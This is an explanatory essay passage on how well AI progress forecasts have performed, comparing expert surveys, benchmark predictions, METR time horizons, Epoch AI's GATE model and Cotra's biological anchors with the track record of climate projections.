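The main dates forecast in these surveys have not arrived yet, so their forecasts of particular tasks are the best test so far. In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could have an AI do them within a year. They gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

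They gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model, meaning adjust an existing model through further training. AI systems came close to that by the end of 2025. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning problems, including fine-tuning the older model GPT-2, with scores scaled so that human experts get 1. The best AI system scored 1.13, although its testers used only five of the problems.

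Forecasts about mathematics were much too cautious. Researchers thought that proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem would each probably take AI more than ten years. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, in October 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later, at least seven years earlier than the researchers had forecast. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an achievement whose timing nobody could predict. They argued that people can predict progress that comes from steady work, but not progress that needs a new idea.

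The researchers had become more cautious about tasks in general. In the newer surveys, they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they had been asked about in 2016. But between 2022 and 2023 they moved their dates earlier for 21 of 32 tasks, though the average across all 32 was only one year earlier.

Forecasts for a single year are easier to score. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The table shows the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and adds a skill score against a forecast of no change, calculated the same way as for the climate projections.

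| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
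| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The five benchmark forecasts average 0.79, a little higher than the climate projections' 0.69. But the benchmark forecasts covered one year, and the climate projections typically covered about thirty. Some starting values were also out of date, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while people were still answering. Using o3's score as the starting value lowers the SWE-bench result from 0.73 to 0.23. The SWE-bench forecast was the only one of the five that was too high, and flaws in the benchmark may be part of the reason. OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

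Forecasts of things other than benchmark scores were worse. People expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times, so they underestimated it by almost half. They also expected the public to become far more worried about AI than it did.

The same people gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were for hacking, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Probabilities can be scored by averaging the squared gap between each one and the outcome, with a "yes" counted as 1, so lower scores are better. The forecasters scored 0.26, while answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are very few, but the forecasters showed no skill at predicting risks on them.

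The expert panel's forecast for 2026 already looks too low. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

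The experts predicted the first eight-hour result for 2030, and the superforecasters predicted it for 2028. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than 80 percent, but the experts' date already looks too late.

### Did any method do better?

Over one year, extending a trend worked fairly well for benchmarks but failed for revenue, because revenue growth sped up. Epoch AI says the Cybench forecast was low partly because some forecasters ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the test was hard. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later. Accurate one-year forecasts are therefore weak evidence of whose date for human-level AI is right.

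The record of decades-ahead forecasts is too thin to rank the methods. Extending the growth of computing power and polling 67 people both gave better dates than the founders' intuition, but neither has produced a confirmed forecast of human-level AI. Shannon's judgement that human-level AI was a long way off was right for at least sixty years, but he gave no date that anyone could have planned around.

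Vague definitions mattered little when the forecasts were far wrong. Simon's machines clearly did not exist in 1980, even without a precise definition of "any work". Vague definitions matter now because AI systems in 2026 surpass most professionals at some tasks and fail at others, so a forecast of "human-level AI" for the 2020s can look right or wrong depending on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking when more than half of its panel will agree that its definition has been met.

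Several forecasts will reach their dates soon. In 2023 researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the Turing test is 2029, and Vinge's latest date and the AI Futures Project's median are both 2030. If "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, which the 2023 researchers expected to be more than ten years away, AI could do all software-based tasks well before it meets their definition.

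## Which parts of an AI forecast work like a climate projection, and which do not?

An AI forecast can follow the same steps as a climate projection. The forecaster assumes a path for investment in computing power, as a climate modeler assumes a path for emissions, and then uses a formula to estimate how capable the resulting AI systems will be. Researchers can measure the early steps well. But nothing in AI corresponds to the physics that links CO2 to warming, and errors in the assumed growth of computing power compound much faster than errors in emissions did.

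| Climate projection | AI forecast | How well researchers can measure the AI step |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions, which build up as CO2 | Investment in chips, which supplies computing power | Well, but the growth rate can change within a year |
| Forcing formula | Scaling laws, which give a model's test error from its size and training data | Well, but as a fitted curve |
| Regional climate | Ability at particular tasks | Fairly well for software, less well elsewhere |
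| Damage from warming | Effects on jobs, safety and society | Poorly |

### Computing power in place of emissions

Researchers count computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. They have good records of its growth, but the rate depends on what they count and when. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the growth in computing power used to train the most notable models, and Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the chips that companies sell.

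| Quantity | Growth per year | After ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| New chip capacity, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| All chip capacity in use, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 150,000 times |
| Training of notable models, since 2010 | 4.1 times | 1.3 million times |
| New chip capacity, in 2023 | 6 times | 60 million times |

A forecaster in 2023 could have defended a forecast of sixfold annual growth for new chips, and a forecaster today could defend 2.5-fold. After ten years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 6,000. In the CO2 example, doubling the growth rate of emissions raised the CO2 level by only 10 percent after 40 years.

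An error in forecasting new chips matters more than an error in forecasting new emissions, because the air already holds a large stock of CO2, while most chip capacity is recent. If total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, companies added about 70 percent of it in the past 12 months.

The input to an AI forecast is also harder to define than CO2. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone had grown 2.6-fold. The higher figure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

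Money and electricity could slow the growth of AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. In June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended the trends in computing power, electricity and data to 2030 and judged that companies could probably overcome each of the limits it examined.

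### Scaling laws in place of the forcing formula

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its test error measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. Scaling laws are formulas for that error. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

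Here L is the test error, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the number of word pieces in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion word pieces should have an error of 1.94. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so increasing both N and D tenfold takes 100 times as much computation and should lower the error to 1.81.

Like the forcing formula, this formula has diminishing returns and lets a forecaster calculate the result before anyone builds the model. But the constant in the forcing formula comes from how CO2 absorbs infrared, which does not change. Hoffmann's team got its constants by training several hundred models and fitting a curve, and a new training method or a different mix of text can change them. Two years earlier, a team at OpenAI had fitted another curve and concluded that developers should use most extra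 computing power for bigger models. Hoffmann's team found that they should increase the amount of training text as fast as the size of the model.

A larger problem is that an error of 1.81 has no obvious connection to what the model can do. Epoch AI tried to connect the two in 2023 with its Direct Approach, the subject of Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*. As the error approaches its floor, a judge needs a longer passage to tell the model's writing from a person's. In the example, 100 times the computing power cuts the error above the floor from about 0.25 to 0.12, so the judge needs roughly twice as much text. If nobody could tell a model's writing from a scientist's over the length of a whole paper, the model could presumably do the scientist's written work.

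With its default settings, the Direct Approach gave a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch AI presented this result as conditional on trends in computing power and algorithms continuing, not as its overall view, so it is a projection in the climate scientists' sense.

Test error has also become a less complete guide to progress. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and from letting models work longer on each problem. Neither is part of Hoffmann's formula. According to Epoch AI, leading laboratories said in early 2025 that they could keep up the growth of reinforcement learning for only one or two more years before running short of computing power.

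### Measured abilities and regional climate

METR, whose task-length measure the expert panel tried to forecast, has one of the longest records of what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measure works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than 100 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

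An exponential curve fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line. METR did not use an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would give very different estimates of where growth levels off. The measurements therefore support the trend but do not show how long it will last.

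AI abilities vary by task much as warming varies by region. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A good forecast for software may therefore be far off for medicine or construction.

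AI models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. METR (2026) reported in February that models had nearly saturated its expanded set of tasks, and since May it has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable. AI researchers therefore have to keep building harder tests and linking the results, whereas climate scientists could keep using the same temperature scale as the planet warmed.

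A high average score does not guarantee ability at a particular job, either. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its test tasks suit someone new to a project, whereas an experienced employee relies on years of context. Most of them come from a few technical fields. The tasks also have clear, automatically graded answers, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score.

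### How one model gets from spending to automation

*GATE* (2025) describes a model by Epoch AI that covers the whole chain from investment to economic growth. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for the same result, effective compute doubles.

The model first calculates how much to spend on chips and on research into better hardware and software, choosing the amounts that give people the most valuable consumption over time. Research increases the computing power each dollar buys and makes each FLOP more effective. Some of the resulting computing power goes into the largest training run, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. Letting models work longer on hard tasks can improve their abilities as much as making that run up to about 300 times larger.

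The response comes next, as a formula for the share of work tasks that AI can do. With the default settings, it is roughly

share = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.5) / 6

where C is effective compute. The share stays at 10 percent until C reaches 10^30.5 FLOP, then rises by 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase, and reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5. The forcing formula is logarithmic too, but its constant comes from physics, whereas Epoch AI took the figure of 10^36.5 from a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it largely by comparing AI with the human brain. Epoch AI lets users choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a range of 100 million to one. Charney's range for climate sensitivity was three to one.

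The table gives a simplified calculation of how the two kinds of error combine. It assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate from the start of 2025, although spending in the real model varies from year to year. The slower rate is Cotra's assumption, and the faster one comes from later measurements.

| Effective compute needed for full automation | Date if growth is 3.6-fold a year | Date if growth is 10.7-fold a year |
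|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 2033 | 2029 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP | 2039 | 2033 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2048 | 2037 |

Before rounding to whole years, the input error moves the central date by about seven years, and the uncertain response moves the date by about eight years at the faster rate or 14 at the slower one. Assuming constant growth also leaves out the model's limits. By default, the model caps software at 10,000 times today's efficiency. A threefold yearly improvement would reach that cap in a little over eight years, so the latest date in the fast column is probably too early.

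The time chips need to exchange data might also prevent full automation. The paper cites a study which found that this delay could severely restrict training beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. If training stopped at 10²⁸ FLOP, the best possible software and the longest working times would bring effective compute to 10^34.5 FLOP, enough to automate about 70 percent of tasks. If it stopped at 10³¹ FLOP, they would bring effective compute high enough to automate all tasks. The model also leaves out data, which could become scarce for tasks that need physical experiments.

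The last step, from automation to economic growth, is less certain still. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks while people did the rest. The rise in output would depend on how far plenty in some tasks can make up for scarcity in others. With the default setting, output would grow about 1.9-fold, but across the range that Epoch AI allows, the increase runs from 8 percent to more than sevenfold. The model has only two settings for workers whose tasks AI takes over: either they all move smoothly to other tasks, or they never work again. It also leaves out competition between AI companies and the creation of new kinds of work.

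The early climate projections stopped at temperature, so they don't show whether forecasters can manage this last step. Forecasters who also projected sea level made much larger errors.

### What went wrong with biological anchors

Enough time has passed to check part of Cotra's forecast. Her method, biological anchors, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train an AI that could match people. It used several comparisons with nature, including the computing done by a human brain and the computing done by all animal brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. She combined the resulting estimates into a weighted average, projected how fast effective compute would grow, and found that it would reach that average in the early 2050s.

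*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses researcher John Crox's check of these assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of company spending and computing per dollar were close. However, she expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by 200 percent. That assumption accounts for about three-quarters of the yearly error on a logarithmic scale. The total error compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

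Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She lowered that rate, an improvement of about 70 percent a year, because she thought progress on a much broader task would be slower. Later research found that the measured speed can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the gains, and hard ones. Algorithmic efficiency is therefore a less reliable input than the concentration of a gas, because its value depends on the task used to measure it.

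When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Like the correction of Hansen's scenario B, this removes a known input error. But Hansen's critics could compare his model's response with measured warming, while nobody has yet trained an AI that meets Cotra's definition, so nobody can check how much computing that takes. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the anchors may have produced a sensible estimate by luck.

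Some critics saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on just one or two guesses, such as its guess about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, thought Cotra was overconfident because she gave key quantities single values instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the anchors altogether and expected a new kind of AI to make them irrelevant. No such change had occurred by early 2026, though he was right that 2050 was too late.

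### Research that speeds itself up, and forecasts that change behaviour

In the energy balance model, two runs that start at different temperatures drift together, because a warmer planet sheds more heat. AI development may lack this stabilising effect. *GATE* uses a standard formula for the growth rate of software efficiency, S:

growth rate = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is the amount of research and θ is a constant. φ defaults to 0.32, so if research stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 20 percent as good ideas become harder to find.

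In the published model, R is money. Suppose instead that AI systems do the research, and that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. R then rises in proportion to S, and the combined exponent is λ − φ. Epoch AI estimates λ for research labour at about 0.4, which makes the exponent +0.08, so progress would speed up without new chips. If λ were 0.3, the exponent would be −0.02 and progress would slow. The best data for Epoch AI's estimate come from a chess program, and real research also needs computing power for experiments, so nobody can be confident whether the exponent is positive. Davidson's 2023 model allowed for AI speeding up research, which brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

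Forecasts also affect investment in AI. Epoch AI's model has an optional setting in which investors are unsure how much computing power automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see results. Their uncertainty can delay spending and therefore automation. A confident forecast of rapid progress could speed up automation by attracting money for chips, while a frightening one could lead governments to restrict training. Climate forecasts have changed policy too, but policy changes the CO2 level far more slowly than investment or regulation can change AI development.

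Forecasters also keep revising their dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one author's median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

### Does the success of climate projections carry over?

Epoch AI and METR extend measured trends and state the conditions their projections depend on. Their strongest evidence is that computing power has grown quickly for 15 years and that time horizons rose exponentially for six years. The approach works best over a few years and for quantities that someone already measures. Cotra's forecast shows how soon the approach can fail when one growth rate is a guess.

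Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, object specifically to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster could justify such an estimate with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record. Their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that all three are missing. For asteroid impacts, scientists can count thousands of small ones and work out the frequency of large ones, because the system is purely physical. They consider estimates of the computing an AI needs, based on the human brain, far more tenuous.

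They cite a forecasting tournament in late 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. They also calculate that a track record can't settle who is right. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of telling a perfect forecaster from one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1 percent.

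The argument is strong against precise probabilities of extinction but applies much less to forecasts of computing power or test scores, which people can check within a year or two. Astral Codex Ten adds that uncertainty is no reason to assume everything will stay normal, since an unreliable forecast can be too late, as Cotra's was, as well as too early.

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead describe several scenarios for AI progress to 2030, including ones in which it slows, continues or speeds up. This avoids false precision, but readers can't tell how likely each scenario is, a weakness Nordhaus and Yohe also saw in energy scenarios. A scenario that starts with how capable AI becomes also lacks the separate input and response that can be checked in Hansen's scenarios.

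The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani rejects the comparison with climate in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a criticism of the view that the far future should dominate our moral choices. He argues that climate forecasts rest on laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop or reverse. He was answering Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who thought that the two problems "differ in degree but not in kind". Daniel argued that both kinds of forecaster use laws and trends, since anyone projecting the climate of 2100 also has to extend social trends.

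Masrani and Daniel are each right about a different part of a forecast. Masrani's distinction applies to how the system responds to its inputs, which climate scientists could work out from the physics of radiation and AI forecasters estimate from fitted curves. Daniel's reply applies to the inputs themselves, because emissions forecasts were also based on trends, and were often poor. Their errors did little harm to climate projections for 40 years only because CO2 builds up slowly, and errors in forecasts of computing power would not be dampened in this way. Masrani also quotes sceptics who doubted that anyone could project the climate decades ahead, but the record since 1970 has gone against them.

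His deeper argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that the course of history depends on new knowledge, which nobody can predict. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain his prediction, he has to describe a wheel, which amounts to inventing it. But forecasting how fast inventions will improve efficiency does not require knowing what they will be. Algorithms became more efficient year after year although nobody could have listed the improvements in advance, and Epoch AI still puts the gain at about threefold a year.

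Popper's argument does explain why extending this rate for decades is risky. Cotra's assumption about the rate was her worst, and no theory gives the limit on software efficiency. In Epoch AI's model, users can set that limit anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times today's efficiency.
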